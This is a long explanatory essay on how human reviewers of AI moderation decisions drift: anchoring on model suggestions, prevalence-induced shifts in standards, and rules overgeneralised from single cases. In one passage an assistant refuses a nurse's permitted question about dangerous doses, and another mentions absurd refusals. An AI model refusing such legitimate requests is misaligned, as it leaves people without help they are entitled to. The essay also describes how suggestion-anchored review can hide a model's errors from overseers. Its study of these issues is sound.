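Policy decisions often have no known correct answer to check against. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) chose a task with the same difficulty for *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* and collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 crowdworkers. The main material was 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccines. Five people read each excerpt and chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism" and "getting back to normal".

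A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw labels from a 2023 version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, presented in one of three ways. One group saw a line of "suggested tags" under the excerpt, another saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and a third saw the suggested labels already highlighted on the form. Schroeder and colleagues then counted how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators also applied.

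| Annotators who applied GPT-4's label | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Unanimous support was highest, at 38 percent, when the form came with the labels highlighted. The note about AI made little difference to the majority's choices. This fits anchoring better than a special trust in machines, although people who saw unattributed tags may have assumed the researchers had written them. The majority applied 65 percent of the suggestions from Llama 3.1, Meta's open model.

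Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, spending 66 to 79 seconds on an excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, though some of the extra time probably went on an added question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the community better, but they failed the built-in comprehension checks about as often as those without them.

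The change was large enough to alter what a reader would conclude from the conversations. The majority found the motive "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with GPT-4's tags on the screen.

The experiment shows that the labels moved a long way towards the model's, even though a person looked at every one. It doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse. People choosing among 20 labels probably overlook some that apply, and GPT-4 may have reminded them of these. The unaided annotators also agreed with one another only weakly to moderately, so their majority is an unreliable standard.

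*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a milder result from a small check. Two annotators labelled the emotions in short texts, first with a model's answers in view and then without them. Hiding the answers lowered agreement only slightly and added about 50 percent to the time. With only two annotators and 40 texts in the first round, this is weak evidence against a strong pull, but it does suggest that showing a model's answers can save time on quick, intuitive judgements.

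### Grading a model on labels it influenced

Schroeder and colleagues also scored GPT-4 against the annotators' labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its text suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the annotators had seen Llama's suggestions.

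GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the entire gain came from a change in the reference labels. Either 0.47 was too low because the assisted labels are closer to the truth, or 0.79 is too high because they aren't, and the scores alone can't show which.

The usual measures can be very misleading. In a hypothetical team, a model and five reviewers each get 75 percent of two-way decisions right, and their errors are independent. The company then starts showing reviewers the model's answer. Each reviewer copies it 60 percent of the time, regardless of the case, and otherwise judges as before.

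| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer is right | 75% | 75% |
| Two reviewers agree | 63% | 76% |
| The model matches the majority of five | 70% | 95% |
| The majority of five is right | 90% | 78% |

If half the cases are violations, kappa between reviewers rises from 0.25 to 0.52. Individual reviewers are no more accurate, and majority voting has lost most of its benefit because reviewers now share the model's mistakes, but the model appears to have become excellent and the team more consistent. The company could detect the problem only from the last row, which it can't calculate without answers from an independent source.

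Beck and colleagues note that studies reporting high-quality labels from model suggestions often measure quality by agreement between annotators, which can be high simply because they all saw the same suggestions. They also cite earlier work in which errors were more systematic when labels were pre-filled and more random when annotators worked unaided. Errors that follow the model's pattern shift the rule toward the model's judgments.

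Suggestions can also stop a review queue from correcting a misplaced line. Suppose the guidelines put the line at 60, but the model has drifted and restricts everything above 57. The company sends cases between 57 and 60 to its reviewers, who would restrict only 20 percent of them unaided. Retraining on those labels would move the line back up. If reviewers see the model's "restrict" and copy it 60 percent of the time, the share of "restrict" labels becomes

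$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.68$

Most labels now repeat the model's mistake, so a flexible model trained on them keeps its line near 57. Copying more than 37.5 percent of the suggestions is enough to cause this. The company has paid for human review of exactly the right cases but wrongly concludes that its model is fine, and repeated retraining can carry that error forward.

### Clinicians who fixed errors and added less

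Trained people might resist a machine's suggestions better than crowdworkers, who have little reason to defend their own view. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) tested 18 clinicians from nine US medical institutions. Fourteen were third- or fourth-year medical students and four had graduated, so they had expertise but not long careers. They marked medical terms in patients' notes and matched each one to a concept in a vocabulary of more than 400,000.

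For most participants, the software had already assigned concepts to about three-quarters of the terms, and 15 percent of those concepts were wrong. The typical participant left 17 percent of the wrong concepts unchanged. One left 8 percent and another 58 percent, and neither figure reflected how well that person had done the task earlier. Ten participants accepted "persistence", meaning mental perseverance, as the concept for a patient's persistent cough.

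Some participants also saw markings around text that shouldn't have been marked, and they kept a third of these markings. Warning flags on the software's low-confidence suggestions made no noticeable difference.

The pre-filled notes had a larger effect on the terms that clinicians added themselves. The typical participant with pre-filled notes found 58 percent of the terms that the software had left unmarked, compared with 74 percent for the typical participant without them. The group without pre-filled notes had only three people, but a comparison with participants' own earlier work suggests the same effect. Participants with pre-filled notes found 12 percent fewer such terms than before, on average, while the others found 4 percent more. In the exit survey, participants with pre-filled notes thought that the software had made the remaining terms easier to find.

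A moderator whose screen highlights suspect passages could make the same mistake. She might correct several bad highlights and reasonably feel that she was keeping the software in check, while missing a violation it hadn't highlighted. Her labels would then correct the model's false alarms more reliably than its missed violations, so training on them would make the model more permissive.

The clinicians had learned where the software was reliable and trusted it there. In an earlier stage, the software offered ten possible concepts for each term they selected. When the right concept was missing for terms the software normally handled poorly, they searched further 82 to 85 percent of the time. When Levy and colleagues secretly removed the right concept from lists that would normally have contained it, participants searched further only 73 percent of the time and found far fewer correct concepts.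 A review team will presumably also learn where to trust its model, and that trust may be out of date as soon as engineers install a new one.

Experience doesn't guarantee protection in medicine either. Levy and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which decision aids helped the weaker readers and hindered the best. The *International AI Safety Report* also lists medical diagnosis among the areas with evidence of automation bias.

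### Flags on Wikipedia edits

Software can influence a decision just by drawing someone's attention to an item, without proposing an answer. Wikipedia's volunteers can switch on a tool that adds coloured flags to edits a machine-learning model scores as possibly damaging. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, compared edits just below and just above the flagging thresholds in 23 language editions. These edits have almost the same score, so a sudden jump at the threshold in how often volunteers undo them is probably due to the flag.

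On English Wikipedia, volunteers undid about 6 percent of edits just below the threshold for "maybe damaging" and about 17 percent of those just above it. At the threshold for "likely damaging", the share undone rose from about 25 to 47 percent.

The flag may have brought bad edits to these volunteers' attention without changing their judgment, since an unflagged edit often survives because nobody checks it. To find out whether the extra removals were mistakes, TeBlunthuis and colleagues looked at how often a third editor reversed them. For edits by people without an account, the share of removals that someone reversed fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.1 to 2.8 percent. By the community's own standard, the extra removals were no worse than the usual ones.

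But volunteers undid 33.5 percent of these edits below the threshold and 50.2 percent above it, so disputed removals still rose from about 10 to about 14 per 1,000 edits. The third editor may also have seen the same flag and hesitated to overrule it.

Reviewers are biased even without a model's suggestion. Around the "maybe damaging" threshold, volunteers undid 13.5 percent of unflagged edits by people without an account but only 4.6 percent of similar edits by people with one. When the edits were flagged, they undid 19.2 and 14.3 percent. The flag narrowed the gap by leading volunteers to examine account holders they would otherwise have trusted. This result didn't hold for every group, since flags at that threshold affected account holders without a profile page more than those with one.

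If a company trained a new model on decisions like these, its labels would jump sharply at the threshold its engineers had chosen for flagging edits. Edit quality changes smoothly there, but the new model could still learn to draw its line near that threshold. Wikipedia reduces this risk by having volunteers label training edits separately, on a screen that hides who made each edit.

### When the suggestion is better than the reviewer

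If a model really is more accurate than the reviewer, following it improves the labels, and hiding its answer would only preserve human mistakes. Let *m* be the share of suggestions that are right, *g* the gain in reviewers' accuracy when they see a right one, and *l* the loss when they see a wrong one. Showing suggestions helps on average if

$m\,g > (1-m)\,l$

The relevant value of *m* is the one for the cases people review. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) show in *Human-AI Complementarity* how much this can differ from the average. At Google DeepMind, they built an AI fact-checker and had crowdworkers judge the same 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's model. The fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time and individual crowdworkers 75.1 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, compared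 with 71.3 percent for the crowdworkers' majority. A queue that collects the model's uncertain cases therefore shows reviewers the model's least reliable suggestions.

Jain and colleagues showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for these uncertain sentences. When raters saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict together, their accuracy rose from 71 to 86 percent where the verdict was right but fell where it was wrong, with no clear improvement overall. With *m* at about 60 percent, a loss of about 22 points on the wrong verdicts is enough to cancel the gain, but at 88 percent the gain would outweigh any possible loss.

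The only version that clearly raised accuracy overall showed raters search results and quotations from web pages, without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict. Raters' accuracy rose from 71 to 79 percent where the fact-checker had been right and did not fall where it had been wrong. A system that accepted the fact-checker's confident verdicts and sent the rest to raters with this evidence was 91.3 percent accurate, compared with 89.3 percent with unaided raters and 87.7 percent for the fact-checker alone.

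After the pool of raters had gained practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than working alone. A suggestion that helps a team in its first month may therefore make its labels less accurate later, even if the model hasn't changed.

A rater can search the web for sources on a factual claim, but not for what "mainly" means in a guideline. The nearest equivalent for the padlock request would be to show the reviewer the relevant passage of the rules and the relevant details, without a recommended decision. Even that could steer the reviewer, because someone has to choose the passage.

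Notes explaining a post's hidden meaning had similarly mixed effects in a simulated moderation task. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) had 454 crowdworkers judge 30 posts, some with a note on the prejudice the post implied. Correct notes written by experts raised accuracy on subtly toxic posts by 7.2 percentage points. Notes from GPT-3.5, now a very old model, were right about only 60 percent of those posts. When one of its notes wrongly described a toxic post as harmless, the share of people who judged that post correctly fell from 55 to 40 percent. If labels like these were used for training, the model's error would make the rule more permissive, and the change would be attributed to human reviewers.

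These participants were playing the part of moderators, but *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which real moderators relied too heavily on algorithmic suggestions and their judgements came to match the AI's closely.

A company can keep some of the benefit of a model's suggestions by showing them only after reviewers have made their own first judgement. Annotators worked this way in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker. The model still caught things they had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which was a clue to the speaker's diet. Because the first labels were independent, the researchers could also see where the annotators and the model really disagreed, which is the main advantage of blind review.

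Better models will make good suggestions more often, but reviewers may also check their suggestions less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose one model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and reviewers catch half of its 100 mistakes. A later model is right in 980 cases, and its reviewers, who have grown used to agreeing, catch a tenth of its 20 mistakes. If reviewers never overrule a right answer, wrong labels fall from 50 to 18, but corrections also fall, from 50 to 2, leaving engineers with almost no human evidence of where the new model draws the line wrongly.

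## How the mix of cases shifts a reviewer's standard

Even when the model's suggestion is hidden, the requests a reviewer has already read can still influence her, because she may compare the padlock request with them. A man who has lost a key seems harmless after a morning of people asking how to disable the alarms in houses that clearly aren't theirs, but after ordinary household questions he may be the most suspicious person she has come across all day.

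The mix of cases changes whenever a company changes what it sends to reviewers. If engineers improve the classifier so that it refuses most requests from obvious burglars without review, reviewers see fewer clear violations. They may then start to judge borderline requests differently, even though the guidelines and those requests are the same as before.

*No Time Like the Present* (2022), a paper on automated comment moderation, distinguishes two kinds of concept drift. In "virtual" drift, the incoming comments change, for instance because people invent new insults. In "real" drift, moderators change their minds about what counts as abuse. The experiments below suggest that virtual drift can cause real drift.

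### Dots, faces and research proposals

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments on what happens when something people are looking for becomes rare. In the simplest, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and decided whether each was blue. Half the dots came from the blue end of the scale throughout for some students, while for the others that share fell from 50 percent to 6 percent. By the end, the students who saw fewer blue dots were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the other students' answers had hardly changed.

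The shift also occurred when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become less common, and when the drop was sudden. In another version, they asked students to answer consistently and offered some of them a chance to win $10 for doing so. The coefficient that measures the shift was 22.0 without the request, 27.8 with the request alone and 15.3 with the request and the prize. The prize may have reduced the shift but didn't eliminate it. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

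Students who judged computer-generated faces did much the same, and began to see milder faces as threatening once threatening ones were rare.

In the experiment closest to policy review, Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as members of a research ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals. The researchers had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical by the average scores online raters gave them. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it is a remedy for itching. For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the rest, that share fell in steps after the first 96 proposals, to about 4 percent (roughly three) of the last 72.

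Students who saw fewer unethical proposals became more likely to reject ambiguous ones, while the other group didn't. Levari and colleagues report a regression coefficient of 5.10 for this shift, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.09 to 7.10. The interval is well above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The coefficient describes how the link between a proposal's ethical score and its rejection changed over time, so it can't be read as a percentage of extra rejections. The paper shows rejection rates only in a chart.

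These students had no written rules to apply, which probably let their standards shift more easily than a trained reviewer's would. The warnings and prizes were tested only with dots, so the experiments don't show whether warning an ethics board would help.

### Judging a case by its neighbours

Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, discuss one explanation, called range-frequency theory. It holds that people judge a case partly by where it falls between the mildest and the most extreme cases they have seen, and partly by its rank among those cases. A simple version is

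$J = wR + (1-w)F$

Here *R* is the case's position in the range, from 0 to 1, *F* is the share of recent cases that were milder, and *w* is the weight on the range. Suppose a queue's severity scores are spread evenly from 40 to 80, *w* is one half, and a reviewer restricts any case with *J* above 0.5, which here means any score above 60. The padlock request scores 58, so its *R* and *F* are both 0.45 and she allows it.

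Now a new filter removes 90 percent of the cases above 60. The range is still 40 to 80, but 82 percent of the remaining cases are milder than the padlock request. The request's *J* rises to 0.63, so she restricts it. Her threshold for restricting requests has moved from 60 to about 54. A real reviewer doesn't judge by comparison alone, so guidelines would presumably keep her threshold closer to 60.

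Albrecht and Spektor cite later work by Levari in which the shift shrank or disappeared when the rare category also came to include more extreme examples. The formula gives the same result, because a wider range lowers *R*. A reviewer who sees few violations might therefore keep roughly her old standard if some of them are appalling.

Models that learn by minimising mistakes tend to shift the other way. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. The network then favoured the common category and recognised only 61 percent of the rare cases. It was nothing like a modern language model, but the result is a reason not to assume that a classifier and its human reviewers will respond the same way to a change in traffic.

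### Feedback can reverse the shift

Research on visual search had long suggested the opposite, that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). In one simulated baggage check, people missed a far larger share of the guns and knives when 2 percent of bags contained them than when 50 percent did.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that the difference came from whether people learned which of their answers were wrong. They had online participants judge 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without it, and analysed results from 51 of them. In both parts, the share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 10 percent after the first 200 dots. People called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback, as in the earlier experiments, but called fewer dots blue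 with it.

A hypothetical example shows how a change in the mix of cases might shift a reviewer's standard. The reviewer misjudges 10 percent of violations and 10 percent of acceptable cases. If half of 1,000 cases are violations, she misses 50 and wrongly restricts 50. If the share of violations then falls to a tenth, she misses 10 and wrongly restricts 90. If someone tells her about every mistake, nine out of ten corrections will be for being too strict, and she will probably restrict less. Without feedback, she can notice only that the share of cases she restricts has fallen from 50 percent to 18 percent. She may conclude that she has become too lenient and start restricting more.

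When violations become rarer, restricting less is sometimes the right response. Suppose the padlock message is twice as likely to come from a burglar as from a tenant when the two are equally common. If burglars make up half of the people sending such requests, there is a 67 percent chance that the man is a burglar. If they make up a tenth, the chance is 18 percent. But when the reviewer knows all the relevant facts and only has to decide whether they break a rule, the number of other violations in the queue shouldn't matter. Restricting more because violations have become rare is hard to defend in either situation.

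Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 people who sorted bumpy shapes from rounded ones. Feedback again made people less willing to report the rarer shape. Without feedback, people counted more shapes as the rarer kind, but only if they hadn't already done the part with feedback. The others kept the cautious standard they had learned there.

Cox (2026) found a similar split in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, where people searched for a letter T among Ls. When Ts were rare, people who got feedback missed them more often. People who got no feedback missed them about as often as when Ts were more common, but they more often reported a T that wasn't there.

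### Skin lesions and blood cells

Medical images are a harder test because the right answer is less obvious and some of the people judging them have relevant training. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected more than 300,000 judgements from 803 users of an image-labelling app. They classified skin lesions, in blocks of 80, as either melanomas (a skin cancer) or harmless moles. Melanomas made up either 50 or 20 percent of a block, and users received feedback either on every answer or on none.

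Researchers in this field measure a person's leaning with the criterion, *c*:

$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$

*H* is the share of melanomas she correctly reports, *F* is now the share of moles she wrongly reports as melanomas, and *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A criterion of zero means she leans toward neither answer, and a higher number means she is less ready to say "melanoma". Someone who reports 70 percent of melanomas and 10 percent of moles has a criterion of 0.38. Psychologists call a high criterion "conservative", but a reviewer with a high criterion for reporting violations is more permissive.

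With feedback, users had a higher criterion when melanomas were rare. Without feedback, the average criterion was 0.34 when melanomas were common and 0.31 when they were rare, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Feedback in one block also affected users' judgments in the next. They were less ready to report melanomas after a block with few of them, and more ready after a block with many. Wolfe found no sign that this effect faded over the next 80 images or with longer gaps between blocks, some of which lasted more than a day. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one. Most users were students or had no medical training, and only one of the 54 doctors identified as a dermatologist, so the study provides little evidence about skin specialists.

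In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) compared 25 novices with 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists. Both groups looked for blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. When the share of blast cells fell from 50 to 20 percent, both groups became less ready to report them if they were given feedback, though the professionals shifted less. Neither group shifted significantly without feedback.

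The professionals were reluctant to report blast cells from the start, perhaps because they were used to seeing few of them at work. The novices who began with feedback kept their higher criterion in the next part, where half the cells were blast cells again but nobody corrected their answers. They showed no sign of readjusting over the 120 images in that part.

| Study | What people looked for | When it became rare, with feedback | When it became rare, without feedback |
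|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Blue dots | Reported less readily | Reported more readily |
| Lyu and colleagues | Rounded shapes | Reported less readily | Reported more readily, unless feedback came first |
| Cox | A letter T | More misses | More false alarms |
| Wolfe | Melanomas | Reported less readily | No significant change |
| Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe | Blast cells | Reported less readily | No significant change |

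### Replications with mixed results

The evidence for the effect of feedback is more consistent than the evidence that categories widen without it. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two successful replications of the colour result, and *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* found that older people shifted less than younger ones in the colour and ethics tasks. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe cite three studies in which people compared photographs of faces without feedback. One found a shift towards the rare answer, one found a small shift and one found none. Earlier research with fingerprint examiners also found no shift without feedback.

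Expertise may also matter. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were less willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while novices were more willing, although the difference between the groups was only just significant.

A 2022 experiment with 419 young women found that they became more likely to judge in-between bodies overweight as they saw more thin ones. Clearer Thinking, a group that replicates published psychology studies, repeated the experiment in 2024 with 201 women and found no significant effect. The group doesn't treat this as strong evidence against the original result. Both experiments rarely showed the bodies most likely to produce a shift, so the smaller sample may have missed a real effect. Albrecht and Spektor add that researchers found the effect for women's bodies but not for men's, which is hard to explain if the effect depends only on how often people see something.

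Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that categories widen most reliably when people get no feedback, don't know how common the target is and have no clear standard to judge by. A rule that depends on the word "mainly" fits those conditions better than a rule against posting someone's home address.

### What people have seen before

Reviewers also bring experiences from outside the queue. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 Americans each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. With other recorded traits held constant, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 22% lower for people who had witnessed toxic content online than for those who hadn't, and 48% higher for people who had been targets of it than for those who hadn't.

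Someone who would otherwise call 40 of 100 comments toxic would call about 34 toxic at the first odds ratio and about 50 at the second. Kumar and colleagues suggest that witnesses compare new comments with worse ones they remember, while former targets sympathise with the person under attack.

These are correlations, so other explanations are possible. People who aren't easily offended may spend more time on rough forums and so witness more abuse. The survey asked about past experiences after the rating task, so the comments people rated may have affected their answers. People with a broad idea of toxicity would probably remember more incidents as attacks on themselves, which could partly explain the result for former targets. But the same bias would also make them more likely to report having witnessed abuse, so it can't explain why witnesses were more lenient.

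### Two queues with the same guidelines

Suppose a company has two teams reviewing break-in requests, both with the line at 60. A new classifier reduces the share of violations in both queues from half to a tenth. One team gets no feedback on its decisions, while auditors regularly return the other team's decisions with the mistakes marked.

The experiments predict that the team without feedback will begin to restrict requests it used to allow, so its line might fall to 57. The audited team will find that most of its errors are now wrongful restrictions, and its line might rise to 63. The sizes of these shifts are invented. The prediction for the audited team has better support, since several experiments found no shift without feedback. If violations became more common instead, as in a wave of abuse, both predictions would reverse.

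If engineers pooled the labels from two equally large teams, the shifts could roughly cancel and leave the model's line near 60. With only one team's labels, the model would become stricter or more permissive, depending on the team.

Audits differ from the feedback in these experiments, which was immediate, covered every answer and came from a fixed key. An auditor checks only a sample, often reports later and sees much the same mix of cases as the reviewers. If nobody checks the auditor's decisions, her idea of a violation may widen too. She would then mark reviewers down for leniency, which could make them stricter too.

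Training could also have a lasting effect on a reviewer's standard. New reviewers might practise on a set in which half the cases are violations, with feedback on each, and then join a queue where violations are rare and feedback is scarce. Wolfe's results suggest they would at first be too ready to restrict, though Wolfe didn't test whether the effect carries over from training to real work.

No published study appears to have tested these predictions on working content moderators or on people who review an AI assistant's answers. The ethics experiment is the closest substitute, but it had no version with feedback, so it can't show whether feedback would reverse the shift when people judge written cases.

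## How decided cases are turned into written rules

A reviewer's standard can shift while the guidelines stay the same. Staff also rewrite the guidelines, often because someone has noticed a case the current wording handles badly.

Suppose an AI assistant's policy forbids it to state the dose at which a medicine becomes dangerous. A user writes that she is a nurse on a night shift, that a patient may have had a painkiller twice, and that she needs to know how much is too much. The assistant refuses and she complains. A reviewer agrees with her and escalates the case to the owner of the medicines policy. The policy owner records the reason for answering, which is that the user is a health professional and needs the information for her work. He then adds an instruction to the policy to answer health professionals' questions about dangerous doses.

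The reviewer made a decision about one nurse. The rule written from that decision also covers dentists, vets and, in practice, anyone who types "I'm a nurse", though nobody at the company has looked at those cases.

### From a disagreement to a new sentence

OpenAI described a procedure for revising policies in *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023).

1. Policy experts write a guideline, choose a small number of examples and label them as they think the guideline requires.
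2. GPT-4 reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its choice and look for ambiguous wording.
4. They clarify the guideline and repeat the process until they are satisfied with it.

GPT-4 is an old model, but a company can use the same procedure with a current one. It is a good way to find unclear wording, and a person approves every change. But only disagreements between the experts and the model lead to edits. If they agree on 190 of 200 examples, the other ten determine the new wording, which then applies to every request. If both misjudge an example in the same way, their error doesn't lead to an edit.

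Experts may also change their answers as they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners use a tool for checking the output of language models. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change their criteria, which the researchers call "criteria drift". Some criteria depended on which outputs they happened to see. A policy writer therefore can't simply settle the whole standard before applying it, and early labels in a session may follow a different standard from later ones.

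Writing down a reason can create a rule even if nobody edits the policy. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), points out that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. If a reviewer notes "She is a health professional" to explain a decision, that reason applies to millions of other people. If later reviewers take the note seriously, it works much like a clause in the guidelines.

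### Why the case at hand seems typical

Courts in Britain and the United States make much of their law, known as the common law, by deciding individual cases. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought it a merit of the common law that it "decides the case first and determines the ...". The usual defence is that judges can see from a real dispute how a rule will work in practice, while someone writing rules in the abstract has to guess.

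Schauer argues that the real dispute may mislead the judge more than it helps. Anyone who writes a rule has to imagine all the cases it will govern, and the case at hand dominates what they imagine. Schauer draws on three findings from psychology. People judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, so a week after a hurricane they overestimate the chance of another in the next ten years. They also anchor on the first example they consider, even when they know about this tendency. And the striking features of that example affect what they look for in others. A policy writer who has just read the nurse's message will probably think of other worried nurses, and when he tries to imagine a different kind of user, he may still think of someone similar, such as a worried doctor.

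Schauer thinks having to decide the case makes this worse, because the judge wants a fair result for the people in front of her. She could decide against a deserving person to announce a better rule, but judges more often choose the rule that gives the right result in that case.

Schauer's best-known example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*. In 1960 civil rights leaders placed an advertisement in the newspaper that criticised the treatment of demonstrators in Montgomery, Alabama, and contained some trivial errors. The city commissioner in charge of the police sued for libel, and a jury awarded him $500,000. In 1964 the Supreme Court sided with the newspaper. It also ruled that any public official suing for libel must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Forty years later no other country had adopted that rule. Schauer argues that the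 same judges would almost certainly have written a different rule if they had considered officials' libel suits in general, though he doesn't claim that the one they wrote is wrong.

Nobody can check what those judges would have done. Schauer concedes that his examples, too, may be unrepresentative and offers them as evidence that the distortion can occur. The psychological research he relies on mostly concerns estimates and choices, so it only indirectly supports his view of how people draft rules.

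He makes a separate argument about changing existing rules. Even a very good rule sometimes gives the wrong result, and people who see only those failures will keep trying to repair it. Suppose the rule on doses gives the right result for 99,000 of 100,000 requests, and all the complaints come from the other 1,000. A new exception fixes 300 of these but introduces mistakes in 990 requests, or 1 percent of those the old rule handled correctly. Total errors rise from 1,000 to 1,690, while the policy writer sees 300 complaints disappear.

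Schauer doubts that later cases will correct this, because disputes with a clear outcome rarely reach a court, even when that outcome is wrong. A review queue has the same weakness. Once the policy plainly tells the assistant to answer health professionals, it stops escalating their questions. If one does reach reviewers, it is again a single case, which can also mislead them.

### Rules made after notorious events

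Legislators don't need a dispute to settle before they write a law, but they also react to individual cases. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010), in *The Trouble with Cases*, point to the many American laws named after victims. The Brady Law on gun control is named after President Reagan's press secretary, whom a gunman badly injured while attacking the president. Gun control is mostly aimed at professional criminals and domestic violence, so the attack was a poor guide to the problem.

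Schauer and Zeckhauser use the term "penumbra problem" for people's tendency to apply the lesson of a famous case to situations that are only loosely similar. They compare a case to an object that casts a shadow. A rule drawn from the case should cover only the situations in the shadow, which closely resemble the case, but a famous case seems to cast a much larger shadow than it does.

Their most detailed example is the 2009 arrest of Henry Louis Gates, a Black Harvard professor. Gates was forcing open the jammed door of his own house when a passer-by reported a possible burglary. A white police officer arrested him after an angry exchange. Commentators drew opposite lessons, and the city set up a commission that was likely to influence policy. But the case is a poor guide to ordinary police stops, because it involved a distinguished professor in his own home and an officer who taught colleagues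 how to avoid racial profiling.

An AI company faces similar pressure when a newspaper reports an absurd refusal or a shocking answer. Its next policy will have to deal with that exact exchange, or the newspaper will run the story again. But Schauer and Zeckhauser also point out that a court, unlike other rule-makers, always has a live dispute before it. A company can usually answer the nurse, apologise and leave the policy alone until it has seen more questions about doses.

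Schauer gives judges similar advice. They can wait until several cases have come up, decide the first ones on narrow grounds, or give no general reason. Waiting doesn't completely solve the problem, because people may still interpret the later cases in light of the first. He would prefer rule-makers to study many ordinary cases. He observes that nobody would set a speed limit by listening only to drivers who contest their tickets.

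### The case for learning from disputes

Emily Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts Schauer's main point but thinks that judges' habits partly correct the bias. Before changing a rule, a judge normally reads earlier decisions and so finds at least one case in which the rule worked well. For an appeal court, which doesn't hear the witnesses, one or two such examples may be enough to keep the case at hand from having too much influence.

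Looking for similar cases has the same benefit when no existing rule applies. It also tends to keep new rules narrow, because a small extension is easier to reconcile with many old decisions than a sweeping principle is. Sherwin admits she has no data. She also worries that the habit depends on judges following it without much reflection, and that sustained criticism has probably weakened it already.

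The policy writer could copy the habit by reading the last fifty refusals about doses before editing the text. That would help, but if he takes them from the review queue, they will all be cases unusual enough to escalate. He also needs to read ordinary requests that nobody questioned.

Jeffrey Rachlinski, in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, first adds to the evidence against learning from cases. He describes an experiment by Holyoak and Simon in which people decided whether someone was liable for a damaging post on an internet bulletin board. The answer depended partly on whether such a board is like a newspaper. People who read good things about the defendant's character tended to find in his favour, and they changed their minds about the newspaper comparison to suit that verdict. A likeable nurse could similarly affect what a reviewer thinks "medical advice" means, and the reviewer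 would then apply that meaning to other users.

But Rachlinski also sees advantages in building rules from disputes. Courts see the same problem from different sides. In one case a consumer sues over the terms of a credit card, and in another the bank sues a consumer who hasn't paid. A legislature tends to see only one version, in which a new law would take something from the banks and give it to consumers. Many courts also work on the same problem at once. If they reach different answers, later judges and scholars can compare the results and let the bad ones fall out of use.

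Rachlinski thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to fit a rule too closely to one event. In the late 1970s, chemical waste leaked into homes at Love Canal in New York State, and Congress responded with a law on abandoned waste sites. The law suited a place where many families lived on land polluted by a single company that could afford the cleanup. At other sites, some of the polluters had gone bankrupt and the remaining firms had to pay for everything, or the law required empty land to be made clean enough for homes. Rachlinski compares this to a statistical model that fits its original data perfectly but predicts new data badly. The OpenAI procedure carries the same risk if the experts keep editing the rules until the model gets every example right.

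Rachlinski concludes that neither method is better in general. But the strongest part of his argument depends on having many courts, so it is less reassuring for AI companies than for courts. He considers the US Supreme Court the most exposed to errors of this kind, since no court of equal rank tries a different answer. A company with one policy text for all its users is in much the same position. It could regain some of the advantage of having many courts if two teams each drafted the rule independently, using different sets of cases.

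### A model of when hard cases make bad law

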